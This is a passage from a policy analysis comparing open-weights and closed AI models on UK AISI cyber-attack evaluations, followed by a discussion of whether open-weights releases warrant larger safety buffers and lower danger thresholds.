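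The institute acknowledges that it didn't try to get the most out of the open models, and says the results "likely slightly" underestimate them. "Slightly" is a judgement, since AISI would have had to do the work it left out to measure the shortfall. When it ran its full set of 96 short tasks with 50 million tokens each, the open models still matched the same closed ones, so a small token budget doesn't explain the lag on short tasks. Fine-tuning or better software around the model might still reduce it.

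Better elicitation would shorten the lag only if it helped the open model more than the closed one. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If better elicitation got it past that obstacle and it then kept up with Opus 4.6 to the end, its lag on this test would fall from seven months to four. If the same technique also took Opus 4.6 further, the lag might not change, even though both models would be more dangerous.

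Price could matter as well. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. By AISI's estimates, a full run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The price of ten Opus runs would buy 18 runs of GLM-5.2 or about 700 of V4-Pro. Extra attempts help a model that occasionally succeeds, but not one that always gets stuck at the same step.

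AISI says the lag between closed and open-weights models matters because it gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. A later discovery could shorten that time without any new release. Suppose that in December 2026 somebody fine-tunes GLM-5.2 to match Mythos Preview, a closed model from April that brought one of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI has seen. There is no sign that this is close. But if it happened, the ability would be available to everyone who had kept a copy of GLM-5.2 since June, and defenders watching for stronger new models would have had no warning.

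The July estimate no longer covers the strongest open models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten runs. On ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test that Z.ai also uses, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent.

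GLM-5.3, released in August, may be stronger still. Its ExploitBench score of 54.4 percent comes from Z.ai itself, but the company's figure for GLM-5.2 almost exactly matches what UK AISI and CAISI measured, which makes the GLM-5.3 score more believable.

### Whether open models should face a lower threshold

If tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, a developer might stop some distance short of the level of capability it considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call this distance a safety buffer. They add that developers may need a smaller buffer if they can monitor how customers use a model and restrict it when somebody finds a dangerous improvement. A developer can't do either with downloaded weights, so by the same reasoning an open release needs a larger buffer.

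Tse and colleagues generalize this, proposing that an open-weights model should count as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed model. Their reasons are that the developer loses control of the model, and that a skilled team can remove its safeguards and share the result with people who could not have done so themselves. The proposal is somewhat more persuasive because Z.AI, which helped write it, publishes powerful open models and would have to delay some of them.

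Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 50 percent of a set of tasks, and expects later methods to add up to 15 points. The developer could launch a hosted model that scores 45 percent, because it could restrict access if someone found a way to raise the score past 50. It should not publish the weights of a model that scores above 35. If the developer has already fine-tuned the model as an attacker would and included those gains in its score, the margin below 50 percent needs to cover only what future methods might add. Otherwise the developer would count the same gains twice.

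A buffer keeps back some models that would never have become dangerous, which prevents the research and private uses that open weights allow. It also achieves less if people can already download an equally capable model from someone else. Tse and colleagues recommend setting the threshold by an overall judgement of the model, its likely users and how well society can withstand the harm, and they offer no formula for doing so.

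Others reply that open weights are easier to test properly. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model, and outsiders then can't repeat an experiment on the old version. Published weights stay the same, so anyone with the hardware can test them again in five years with better methods. Casper and colleagues count more open research and testing among the benefits of releasing weights. Tse and colleagues also accept part of the argument, and suggest that what the community learns about threats might allow thresholds for open models to rise over time.

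Outsiders' ability to retest open weights after release is a good argument for releasing models that are clearly safe. It is a weaker argument for models whose safety is borderline, because a bad result would come too late to change the decision to release. Attackers can also run these tests, and they have no reason to publish what they find. A developer that keeps its weights private can preserve an old version and retest it too, but outsiders have to trust the company to do this and to report the results.

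However, retesting could show how large the buffer should be. Researchers could test models that have been public for several years, first with the methods available at their release and then with today's, and measure the difference. The results so far vary widely. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5's score on competition mathematics by more than 23 points within about four months, so a 15-point buffer would have been too small. OpenAI's extra methods for gpt-oss added no more than four points on hacking challenges, so 15 points would have been more than enough, at least against the methods of 2025. A buffer based on mathematics could therefore be badly wrong for biology or hacking. Retesting is also hardest for outsiders in those two areas, because developers and governments keep many of the best tests private.
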